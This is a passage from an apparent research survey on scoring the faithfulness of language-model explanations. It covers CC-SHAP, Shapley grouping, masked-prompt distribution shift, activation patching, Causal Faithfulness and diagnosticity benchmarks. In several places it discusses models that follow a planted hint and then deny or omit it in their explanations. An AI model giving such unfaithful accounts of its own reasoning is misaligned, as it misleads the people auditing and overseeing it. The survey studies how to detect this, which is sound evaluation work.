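An obvious remedy is to use larger units as the players. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a software tool that lets users choose words, phrases or whole sentences as the units. A user can, for example, replace the whole name of a Florida city at once, because replacing only "Palm" could produce a city that doesn't exist. *SCAR* (2025), a method for training language models on feedback, uses a grammatical parse to form phrases. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) groups by content, combining similar documents before dividing the credit for a summary.

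The result depends on how one calculates a group's credit. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) distinguishes adding up the members' Shapley values from treating the whole group as one player. In the loan example, adding up the values for the debts gives an agreement of 0.89 when the word is split and 0.45 when the fact is repeated. Treating everything about the debts as one player gives 0.71 in both cases, the same as when the debts are a single token.

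Owen values, which *SCAR* uses, also divide each group's credit among its members. An auditor can use them to look inside a group, but comparing them token by token would make the score depend on the number of tokens again. In the loan example, the score would be 0.58 for both two-token versions.

Grouping words suitably could also resolve the dispute over how to treat absent words. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are statistically independent, interventional and conditional values are the same when each group is a player. They therefore form groups by measuring how strongly features depend on one another. Grouping also reduces computation, and with only about ten groups one can evaluate every coalition and avoid sampling error.

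Making the groups independent also hides the differences among the words in each group. In the two-word example, both words would form one group, and the agreement would be 1. That is right for two mentions of Dr Patel but wrong for the professor's hint and the evidence, because grouping them hides the omission. Grouping by meaning would keep the hint and the evidence apart, but the groups would still depend on each other, so the choice between interventional and conditional values would matter again.

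Even when a group contains only true copies, treating them as one makes it impossible to tell which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on questions whose source fact had a copy in the input. Between 41 and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the listed source was masked but not when every known copy was masked. Masking the group can thus show that the model depends on a fact when masking one place does not. But as Yuan and colleagues point out, if two regions state the same fact, masking either or both cannot show which one the model read. This matters when the copies differ in reliability, such as when a figure appears in both an audited statement and a user's unsupported claim. An auditor could change one copy so that the two disagree and see which one the answer and the explanation follow, although the prompt would then contradict itself.

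The copies also have to be found before they can be grouped. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector that found 55% of the pages with a copy, and 68% of the pages it flagged contained one. Matching numbers and key phrases found more copies, but about three quarters of the matches were wrong, because a figure such as 41% can recur with an unrelated meaning. Groups built this way would leave out some copies and merge unrelated facts.

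## When the model is scored on broken prompts

Grouping words into phrases or facts leaves fewer coalitions to run, but most of them are still prompts that nobody would write. For example, a version of the lobster question has 20 words, counting each label as a word: "Which of these sentences is against common sense (A) Lobsters live in the ocean (B) Lobsters live in the mountains". A coalition that keeps six of them, with ellipses replacing the rest, might read "Which ... sense ... Lobsters ... the ... (B) ... in ...". The model still gives some probability to the answer (B), and the attribution is calculated using that probability like any other.

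Distribution shift means running a model on inputs unlike those it learned from. If many coalitions are fragments like this one, the agreement score partly measures how the model reacts to fragments rather than how it handled the real question.

### How many coalitions are fragments

In a random order, a word is equally likely to enter first, tenth or last. When it enters the 20-word prompt, the number of other words already there is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 19. Half of the effects behind its Shapley value come from prompts that keep at most 9 of the other 19 words, and a quarter come from prompts that keep at most 4. The general formula confirms this. There are $\binom{n-1}{s}$ coalitions with *s* of the other words, and their total weight is the same for every *s*:

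$$\binom{n-1}{s}\cdot\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}=\frac{1}{n}$$

One could weight the coalitions differently. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) contrasts the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, so that the numerous middle-sized ones dominate. In the 20-word prompt, this cuts the weight on prompts that keep at most 4 of the other words from 25% to about 1%, but it also makes the same cut for prompts that keep at least 15, which are closest to the real question. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes Beta Shapley values, which have two settings that can shift weight towards nearly complete prompts. They lose the efficiency property, and the more the weight shifts, the closer the method comes to removing one word at a time. Removing one word at a time gives no credit to a fact that the prompt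 states twice, since either mention is enough.

Few of the fragments still contain the original question. If a prompt needs *k* particular words to make the task clear, all of them come before a given other word in only 1/(*k* + 1) of the orders. The instruction in the lobster question has eight words, so if all of them are needed, only one in nine of the effects measured for "mountains" comes from a prompt with a complete instruction.

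Scoring the model on broken prompts can raise the agreement score. Suppose someone adds a professor's hint towards (B), which we treat as one unit. When the whole instruction is present, the answer depends only on the hint and the explanation depends only on "mountains". If any instruction word is missing, the model produces neither. Each of the eight instruction words then gets 1/9 of the credit for the answer, and so does the hint. For the explanation, the instruction words and "mountains" each get 1/9. The agreement is 8/9, or 0.89, although the explanation has nothing to do with the hint. If the researcher never removes the instruction, the agreement is 0.

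Real models don't depend on every word of an instruction, so this is an extreme case, but the precaution is easy to take. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) took it in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. When a dataset paired a query with a document, they removed words only from the document, because the query tells the model what to do with it.

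### Behaviour that training never shaped

Hase and colleagues also gave an early and careful account of why fragments are a problem. Earlier researchers had argued that when a model does worse on an input with missing words, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input is to blame. Hase and colleagues disagreed in the case of a single trained model, arguing that replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change.

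Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an attribution to show how the model learned to treat a word as evidence. But on inputs that never appeared in training, the output depends partly on the random numbers training started from and on settings the developer chose for other reasons. They call attributions computed from such inputs "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey something other than what people expect.

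In their example, someone trains BERT, a language model, to classify single words as positive or negative, then computes attributions by replacing each word with a mask token. Every attribution compares the output for a word with the output for the mask, which the classifier never saw in training. Suppose two training runs both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. The attribution for "wonderful" is 0.75 in the first model and 0.15 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

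To find which way of removing words disturbs a model least, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two tasks, removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random, and measured the loss of accuracy. They removed the same words with each method, so differences in accuracy came from the method. Replacing the words with a mask token and blocking the model's attention to them both did well. In one comparison, deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best method did. Filling the gaps with likely words from another language model and averaging the results was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it produces the most natural-looking text.

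Their remedy was to add a fragment of each training example that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on fragments by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how important words seemed to be. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short documents, they used a random search to find the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing those words lowered confidence by 56 percentage points in ordinary models and by 32 in the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues attribute such gaps to how easily unfamiliar inputs push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. The retrained models may also have learned to predict answers from fewer words.

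These were small classifiers. A current language model has learned from headlines, lists and cut-off sentences, so it may react more sensibly to a prompt full of ellipses. Experiments on generative models can test whether it does, and the most direct one for CC-SHAP uses pairs of sentences that differ in a few words.

### Words that flip the answer

Suppose a model correctly says that "Lobsters live in the mountains" is against common sense. Replacing "mountains" with "ocean" should flip its answer, so one might expect a good attribution to rank "mountains" above the other words. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) uses this idea to compare SHAP with activation patching. The paper appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and a 2024 preprint of the same title has the same results.

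Activation patching copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to measure their effect. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites some activations with the saved ones, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely than "Rome". If so, the copied activations carry information about the landmark.

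Yeo and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They kept only the pairs in which the model judged both the illogical sentence and its logical counterpart correctly. For each method, they counted how often the words that differed between the two sentences had a higher average attribution than the rest of the sentence. With activation patching, they did in nearly 95% of cases for both versions. With SHAP, they did in 12% of cases for the logical (counterfactual) sentence.

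They also report a joint figure of 50% for SHAP, which takes the original sentence into account as well. If SHAP favoured the changed words in only 12% of counterfactuals, it can't have favoured them in both sentences in 50% of pairs. The 50% may instead mean that when SHAP favoured the changed words in the original, it did so again in the counterfactual half the time. Or the 12% may cover only pairs in which SHAP favoured them in the counterfactual but not in the original, and the 50% those in which it favoured them in both, which would make the total for the counterfactual 62%. SHAP does worse than patching on either reading, but how much worse depends on which is right.

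Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that words that change a prediction need not have the highest attributions. They object to inconsistency and argue that if SHAP treats the words as important in the original, it should do so again after the change that flips the answer. Even this is not strictly required, because "lobsters" matters as much as "ocean" to whether the sentence makes sense, and a correct attribution could favour either.

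The design of the comparison also favours patching. The internal states of unchanged words are identical in both runs at the start, so copying them then has no effect. They can differ only later, after the model has passed on information from the changed words. If a single word differs, copying its state at the start restores the entire original prompt. Patching is therefore almost certain to favour the changed words.

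SHAP could have had the same advantage if its baseline had been the other sentence of the pair. Every unchanged word would then get exactly zero, and SHAP would favour the changed words whenever the answer flipped. So the gap between 12% and 95% may come from what each method compares the sentence with, rather than from fragments. A cleaner test would apply SHAP, with one fixed stand-in, to two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included fragments.

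### Causal Faithfulness

Yeo and colleagues replace CC-SHAP with a score they call Causal Faithfulness, which avoids fragments altogether. It works as follows:

1. Swap a few words so that the prompt stays natural but the correct answer changes.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and save its internal state for every word at every layer. (A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the state of every word.)
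3. Run it on the swapped prompt and record the probability of the original answer, which should now be lower.
4. Run the swapped prompt again with one saved state copied in, and record how much of the lost probability returns. Repeat this for every word from the swap onwards and every layer.
5. Put the results in a matrix, with one entry for each combination of word and layer.
6. Build a second matrix for the original explanation in the same way, averaging over its tokens.
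7. Take the cosine similarity of the two matrices.

Let $p_*(y_j)$ be the probability of output token $y_j$ on the swapped prompt, and $p_{i,l}(y_j)$ its probability after copying in the saved state of word *i* at layer *l*. For an output of *M* tokens, each entry of the matrix is

$$C_{i,l}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl[p_{i,l}(y_j)-p_*(y_j)\bigr]$$

The swap matters because cruder ways of corrupting a prompt can disrupt the model's processing. An earlier version of patching added random noise to the numerical representations of words. On the common-sense task, Yeo and colleagues found that noise left the two answers about equally likely, while a swap reversed which one was more likely. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise treats a swapped prompt as a valid input similar to the model's training data.

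Separating the layers can change the result, as a made-up example with one swapped word, one later word and two layers shows.

| | Swapped word, early layer | Swapped word, late layer | Later word, early layer | Later word, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In both rows, the layers add up to 1.0 for the swapped word and 0.6 for the later one, so a score based on words alone would be 1. Comparing the layers separately gives a cosine of 0.63. Yeo and colleagues argue that knowing which words matter does not show how the model processes them, and that a faithfulness score should consider both. But a model may use different layers for a one-word answer and a sixty-token explanation, even if the explanation is true. Yeo and colleagues concede that nobody has rigorously defined how fine-grained the comparison should be.

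They scored the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, each with and without further training to follow instructions. The tasks were multiple-choice common-sense questions (CoS-E), pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (e-SNLI), and the illogical sentences described above (ComVE). All explanations were post-hoc.

| Task | 2B, base | 2B, tuned | 9B, base | 9B, tuned | 27B, base | 27B, tuned |
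|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| e-SNLI | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| ComVE | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The tuned model scored higher in all nine comparisons, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that tuning tends to make explanations more faithful. However, the base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models had none, so training was not the only difference. The scores also rose with accuracy. The lowest score, −0.06, came from a model that was right 52% of the time on a task with two possible answers. Its answers and explanations may have had little in common because it couldn't do the task.

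Better models also wrote explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated as more plausible, and these ratings rose with Causal Faithfulness. This could mean that more capable models give explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, or that the score partly measures capability. The experiment can't separate the two, because it included no explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Yeo and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small, with 100 examples per task and results averaged over three runs.

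### What swapping words fixes, and what it costs

The swapped prompt is an ordinary prompt, which removes the most obvious objection to CC-SHAP. Heimersheim and Nanda agree that swaps tend to keep a model closer to its normal operation than blanking out activations does. But they also point out that patching traces only the difference between two prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" reveals which parts of the model distinguish the two politicians, but not which parts recognise a question about a country, since those do the same thing in both runs.

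An auditor who swaps the evidence in a question but leaves the professor's hint unchanged will therefore learn little about the hint. The hint could strongly influence the answer and still have almost no effect on either matrix. To detect that influence, the auditor must already suspect the hint and swap it. CC-SHAP at least estimates a contribution for every word of the prompt.

The position of the swap also matters. Because a language model reads from left to right, words before the swap have the same internal states in both runs, and Yeo and colleagues leave them out of the score. They chose examples with the important words near the beginning. If a hint comes at the end of a long question, the score covers only the hint and whatever follows it.

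Making the swaps takes work because each replacement must have as many tokens as the original, and token counts depend on the tokenizer. For two of the three tasks, Yeo and colleagues started from words that human annotators had marked as important and edited them by hand. Causal Faithfulness also requires one run for each combination of word and layer. Yeo and colleagues say it needs fewer runs than CC-SHAP for their smaller models, but with 50 words and 30 layers it takes 1,500 runs, while Parcalabescu and Frank's sampling budget for CC-SHAP is 101.

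Copying one state at a time can also miss causes that act together. If a swap changes two words and the original answer requires both, restoring either word alone doesn't recover the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in the opposite direction, from the swapped run into the original, where disturbing either word is enough to break the answer. That direction misses words when either one is enough to produce the answer. Patching in both directions would help distinguish the AND and OR rules that have identical Shapley values, but Causal Faithfulness uses only one.

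Patching can also reintroduce distribution shift, this time in the model's internal states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius *r*, and two of them are (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41*r* from the centre. In their experiments, three common methods of intervening on models produced states unlike the natural ones.

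Yeo and colleagues copy whole states that the model really produced, but they place them among states from a different prompt. A state computed from "mountains" may sit beside later states computed from "ocean", a combination no prompt would produce. Grant and colleagues stress that such mismatches are often harmless, for example when the difference doesn't affect later layers. Other mismatches activate pathways that normal inputs don't, and the model can then give the expected output for the wrong reason.

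Most importantly, Causal Faithfulness is still an agreement score. Like CC-SHAP, it averages over the explanation's tokens and ignores the overall size of the effects. It also doesn't check what the explanation says. Looking inside the model gives better evidence of what influenced the explanation, but not of whether the explanation is true. If the model follows a professor's hint and then denies it, swapping the hint would affect both the answer and the denial, so the matrices for the two could agree closely even though the denial is false.

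### Training the model on the test prompts

A developer can also train the model to handle masked inputs rather than change the test, as Hase and colleagues did. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended this to any amount of masking. While fine-tuning RoBERTa, they left half of each batch intact and masked between 0 and 100% of the tokens in the other half. Across 16 datasets, average performance on complete inputs did not fall, although training took up to about twice as long. When every token was masked, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common answer, while those with masked fine-tuning did not.

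They also tested statistically whether masked inputs produced unusual internal states. Only masked fine-tuning consistently passed. A test like this can reveal a distribution shift, but passing it can't prove there is none.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, 2026) turns this practice into a requirement. It counts an attribution as faithful only if it meets two conditions. The first, "agreement", is that the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model, for example by masking a word. This is unrelated to agreement between an answer and an explanation. The second, validity, is that the model's training included the altered inputs or explicitly prepared it for them.

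By this standard, SHAP attributions for an ordinary language model are not faithful, no matter how many coalitions are sampled. Such a model is trained to predict the next word from complete text, so it never learns what a missing word looks like. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues therefore trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns by filling in masked words, so its mask token has a learned meaning, roughly "no information here".

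Training of this kind fits Shapley values remarkably well. Suppose the developer draws a masking rate *t* evenly between 0 and 1 and masks each word with that probability. Then the probability that exactly the set *S* of the other *n* − 1 words stays visible is

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^{|S|}\,t^{\,n-1-|S|}\,dt=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

which is the weight of *S* in the Shapley formula. The model thus practises on fragments in the same proportions in which a Shapley calculation uses them. Steerling-8B draws a separate rate for each block of text, so the match holds within a block but not across a long prompt.

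Madsen, Ismail and colleagues attribute outputs to input words using Integrated Gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. This method fits their condition less well. They say the model was trained on the path from the mask to the word, but training includes only the two ends of that path, because a word is either masked or visible. Masking whole words, as a Shapley calculation would, meets the condition more directly.

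Training a model to answer with words missing also teaches it to infer those words from the rest of the prompt. If a professor's hint and the evidence for (B) nearly always occur together in training, the model can learn to treat the evidence as a sign that a hint was masked. Its Shapley values then become closer to conditional Shapley values, which can hide an explanation's omission of the hint. The attributions would correctly describe how the model handles masked prompts, but it may have handled the complete prompt differently.

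Under this requirement, developers must plan for the audit before training. The training data must include the stand-in that the auditor will use. Masking must also continue through later stages of training because, according to Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, fine-tuning is likely to make a model forget the mask token. They suggest that models that generate text from left to right could learn to handle masks too, but expect this to be harder and leave it to future work.

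It is unclear how much masking lowers the performance of large models. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But that comparison combines the effects of masking, less training computation and a module that forces predictions through human-readable concepts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

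Retraining a finished model for the audit would create another problem, because the auditor would be testing a different model from the one people use unless the developer replaced that model with the retrained version.

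## How the score performs when the truth is known

Sampling error, the choice of stand-in, repeated words and broken prompts can distort an agreement score. To find out how often they lead to a wrong verdict, researchers need explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Most published CC-SHAP scores come from ordinary questions, where nobody knows whether the explanation is faithful. Those scores can still show whether CC-SHAP agrees with other tests and whether different research groups get similar values.

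### Eleven models and no answer key

Parcalabescu and Frank's Comparative Consistency Bank compares CC-SHAP with seven earlier tests on the same models and data. It covers eleven open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Ten of the models are base and chat versions of LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, and the eleventh is GPT-2.

In one of the tasks, e-SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows the base LLaMA 2 7B model's results on the six earlier tests that Parcalabescu and Frank report for this task.

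| What the experimenter does | An explanation passes if | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts words into the question | the answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the words | 65% |
| Plants a hint in the question | the answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the hint | 1% |
| Cuts the chain of thought short | the answer changes | 53% |
| Replaces the chain of thought with ellipses | the answer changes | 57% |
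| Adds a mistake to the chain of thought | the answer changes | 58% |
| Rewords the chain of thought | the answer stays the same | 47% |

Some disagreement between the tests is natural. The word-insertion test examines post-hoc explanations, while the other five examine chains of thought. A model that ignores its chain of thought will also do well on a test that rewords the chain and badly on one that cuts it short. But depending on the test, the estimate of how often this model explains itself faithfully could fall almost anywhere between hardly ever and two-thirds of the time.

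The tests also disagree about whether chat training helps. The chat version of the same model passed the tests with planted hints (38%) and rewording (71%) more often, but passed the test with added mistakes much less often (18%). CC-SHAP rose from −0.11 to 0.13 for post-hoc explanations. The chat version had the higher post-hoc score in all 15 comparisons between a base and a chat version of LLaMA 2 or Mistral. Chat models' explanations may be more faithful, but these data can't confirm it.

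Parcalabescu and Frank also checked whether CC-SHAP and the other tests favoured the same individual explanations. CC-SHAP correlated positively most often with the word-insertion test. The added-mistake test came second but also had the most negative correlations. Even a strong correlation would have shown little about whether the scores were right, because none of the tests had known correct answers to compare against.

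Most of CC-SHAP's averages were close to zero. Of the 110 averages (11 models × 5 tasks × 2 kinds of explanation), 100 lay between −0.20 and 0.20, and the mean of all 110 was about 0.03.

### One name, very different values

Later studies report far higher scores under the same name, even on the same dataset.

| Study | Models | Average CC-SHAP on e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Parcalabescu and Frank | LLaMA 2, Mistral, Falcon, GPT-2 | −0.11 to 0.18 |
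| *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* | Gemma-2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | 0.37 to 0.91 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 7 to 72 billion parameters, full precision | 0.74 to 0.88 |

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* reports CC-SHAP averages from 0.15 to 0.98 across its three tasks. Wang and colleagues, who studied quantization, report values from −0.03 to 0.99. A pass mark of 0.8 on e-SNLI would reject every model that Parcalabescu and Frank tested and accept four of Wang and colleagues' six full-precision models.

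One possible reason is that newer models are more self-consistent. That can't be the only reason, because the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored below zero in the original study but averaged about 0.97 on phishing emails in a study by Kuikel and colleagues. They calculated attributions only for the text of the email, and restricting the comparison to one part of the prompt can change the score.

The tasks also differ, even when they share a name. Yeo and colleagues dropped the e-SNLI pairs in which neither sentence bears on the other. For the common-sense task, they showed the model one illogical sentence and asked it to confirm that the sentence was illogical, whereas Parcalabescu and Frank asked which of two sentences was against common sense. A model comparing two sentences may use them quite differently when it answers and when it explains, and a single sentence leaves less room for such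 a difference. The worked examples in the base models' prompts could also raise agreement by guiding both the answer and the explanation, but some chat models scored above 0.9 without worked examples.

The values are also hard to interpret within a single study. On the multiple-choice task of Yeo and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma-2 scored 0.89 and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.15, although both answered 76% of the questions correctly. Their Causal Faithfulness scores, which come from activation patching instead of Shapley values, were almost the same, at 0.39 and 0.37. Across all 18 combinations of model and task, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.18.

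In Wang and colleagues' results, the ranking of models depends on the dataset. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than Llama3-8B on e-SNLI (0.84 against 0.74) but much lower on a set of common-sense questions (0.04 against 0.95).

Wang and colleagues also used the planted-hint test, and its pass rate sometimes moved in the opposite direction from CC-SHAP. When they compressed Qwen2.5-14B to 4 bits with GPTQ, the pass rate on e-SNLI fell from 90% to 42%, while CC-SHAP rose from 0.82 to 0.90. The same thing happened on a set of health claims. When they compressed Llama3-70B to 4 bits with another method, CC-SHAP on e-SNLI dropped from 0.74 to 0.28, while the pass rate barely changed. Both measures declined slightly on average, but in some cases someone choosing a compressed model would reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they used.

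In their follow-up on models that also process images, Parcalabescu and Frank traced low agreement scores partly to explanations relying more on the image than the answers did. They tested four models with 7 billion parameters each. In all four, the prompt's text accounted for at least 85% of the contributions to the answer, but the image's share was 1 to 30 percentage points larger for the explanation. Three models had mostly negative scores on multiple-choice questions. The fourth, mPLUG-Owl3, had a smaller increase in the image's share and positive scores. We can't tell from this whether the explanations were false.

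### Same answer, different reason

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava construct cases where it is known which explanations are faithful. Their method, Causal Diagnosticity, changes what two copies of a model know, with the changes chosen so that both copies give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose one copy learns that the capital of France is Berlin and the other learns that it is London. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer "No". The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, so a good measure should score it higher for the first.

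The result is the measure's diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. (Chan, Kong and Liang had introduced the idea in 2022 for attributions, with random numbers as the unfaithful explanations.) For a set *Z* of pairs, in which *e* is the faithful explanation, *e′* the unfaithful one and *F* the measure,

$$D(F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(e,e')\in Z}\mathbf{1}\bigl[F(e)>F(e')\bigr]$$

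where the bold 1 stands for one if the condition in brackets holds and zero if it doesn't. A measure that guesses gets 0.5, provided that it never gives both explanations the same score.

Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks:

- **Fact checking.** The model answers yes-or-no questions like the one about Paris.
- **Analogy.** The model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". One copy can reason that both cities are capitals. The other has learned that one of them is not, so it can only reason that each city lies in its country.
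- **Object counting.** The model says how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it is still two for a copy that has learned that countertops are fruits and grapes are furniture.
- **Multi-hop reasoning.** The model combines several facts. For instance, it may have to decide whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. One copy learns that Genghis Khan had seven children and the other that he had eleven, and both should answer "Yes".

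In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava "edited" a model by placing the new fact before the question and telling the model to use it. They did not let the model write its own explanations. Instead, they prepared explanations that clearly stated the reason belonging to each edit. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, and CC-SHAP had the following diagnosticity:

| Task | Post-hoc, Qwen | Post-hoc, Gemma | Chain of thought, Qwen | Chain of thought, Gemma |
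|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Analogy | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| Object counting | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

The eight post-hoc results average about 0.55, or 0.52 without the analogy task. The chain-of-thought results average 0.56, or 0.54 without it. Some results differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. The object-counting task had 1,000 questions, so random guessing would usually score within 0.03 of 0.5. Qwen's 0.551 is above that range, but Gemma's 0.466 is below it, which is worse than guessing. The multi-hop task had only 200 questions, and none of its four results is clearly different from guessing. Even a real diagnosticity of 0.55 would mean that CC-SHAP failed to score the true reason higher in 45% of pairs.

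### Beating measures that tie

CC-SHAP did much better than the other two post-hoc measures. The word-insertion test scored 0.000 on every task with both models. Simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer, scored between 0.005 and 0.077.

These measures can score far below 0.5 without usually rating the unfaithful explanation higher, because the formula counts every tie as a failure. Ties are common because the measures give yes-or-no verdicts, and both explanations often get the same one. If a measure ties on 96 of 100 pairs and rates the faithful explanation higher on three of the other four, its diagnosticity is 0.03. Half credit for ties would raise it to 0.51. Ties are almost inevitable for the word-insertion test here because the prepared explanations state a fact about capitals or fruit, and neither will mention an adverb that the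 experimenter inserted into the question at random.

Zaman and Srivastava showed how much ties matter by making the chain-of-thought tests continuous. They recorded how far the answer's probability moved instead of whether the answer changed. One of these tests replaces the chain of thought with ellipses. For Qwen on fact checking, the continuous measure raised that test's diagnosticity from 0.008 to 0.824.

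The comparison for chains of thought is fairer because every measure in it is continuous. CC-SHAP averaged 0.56 over the eight results, about level with the rewording test at 0.55. Adding mistakes averaged 0.51, ellipses 0.49 and cutting the chain short 0.46. Without the analogy task, rewording averaged 0.56 and CC-SHAP 0.54. No measure exceeded 0.5 by more than chance would explain on every task with both models. The ellipses test had the highest score on fact checking, 0.824, but scored 0.280 on the same task with Gemma.

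### Is the test itself sound?

The score could also do poorly because the test is flawed, since the test assumes that each edit to the model worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities that the edited model assigned to the two explanations. It assigned a higher probability to the faithful one nearly every time on fact checking, but less than half of the time on the analogy task, probably because the analogy edits contradicted widely known facts. If a model still relies on the fact that Paris is the capital of France after an edit that contradicts it, the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are swapped.

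The analogy task has a further weakness. An explanation that calls both places cities is true for both copies of the model, so it can't serve as the unfaithful one. This means only the copy with the altered capital can be tested, and the faithful explanation always has the same form. A measure with a fixed bias toward sentences about cities over sentences about capitals would score close to 1, and one with the opposite bias close to 0, even if neither responded to the edits. This could explain why CC-SHAP scored 0.898 with one model and 0.345 with the other. In the fact-checking task, the experimenter can test both copies on the same pair of explanations, so a fixed bias would give exactly 0.5. The averages that exclude the analogy task therefore deserve more weight.

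The probability check also suggests that, on fact checking, choosing the explanation to which the model gave the higher probability would have been right almost every time, far more often than CC-SHAP. This would be a poor measure of faithfulness in general, because models also give high probability to the unfaithful explanations they tend to produce. But it shows that the edited models contained information that distinguished the two explanations, and that CC-SHAP made little use of it.

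This is probably because CC-SHAP averages over every word in an explanation, and "Berlin is the capital of France" and "London is the capital of France" differ in only one. That word depends mostly on the edited fact, but Zaman and Srivastava kept the added facts fixed while they calculated the scores. The facts therefore got no attribution, and CC-SHAP compared only contributions from the question, which was identical in both cases. If they had treated the added fact as part of the prompt, "Berlin" would have made the first explanation more likely and the second less likely, and CC-SHAP would probably have done better.

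To that extent, the experiment is hard on CC-SHAP. But it resembles the many real cases in which a model's reason comes from its training and not from the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava also tested this situation directly. They repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into a model's parameters. In a separate run, they went back to facts in the prompt but let the edited models write the explanations. The post-hoc results for CC-SHAP were as follows:

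| Task | Fact in the prompt, prepared explanations | Fact in the parameters, prepared explanations | Fact in the prompt, model's own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.547 |
| Analogy | 0.345 | 0.130 | 0.233 |
| Object counting | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.414 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 0.475 | not tested | 0.575 |

On fact checking, where the edits worked best, the result is about 0.55 in every version. For chains of thought, the result falls from 0.559 to 0.493 with the fact in the parameters and to 0.510 with the model's own explanations.

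The runs with the model's own explanations seem more realistic, but their labels are less certain. An explanation is labeled faithful because the edited model wrote it, even though it is in doubt whether models explain themselves faithfully. On the analogy and counting tasks, the models often didn't mention the edited fact. Prepared explanations avoid this problem, but they are short and clean, and each pair differs in a single known reason. Real unfaithful explanations may be easier to detect, for example if they go off topic, or harder, if they mix true reasons with false ones.

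Checking which explanation a model finds more probable doesn't show that the edited fact produced the answer. With "Berlin is the capital of France" in its prompt, a model will assign a high probability to a sentence that repeats this, even if it reached the answer "No" in some other way. So the labels may contain errors even on fact checking, which would pull a good measure's diagnosticity towards 0.5. These errors are unlikely to account for the whole shortfall, because if CC-SHAP always preferred the truly faithful explanation, 45% of the labels would have to be wrong to produce a result of 0.55.

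### Do Shapley values predict the effect of an intervention?

Researchers can get a different kind of known truth by changing something inside a model and observing what happens. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* to test the attributions themselves, without any explanations. They used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

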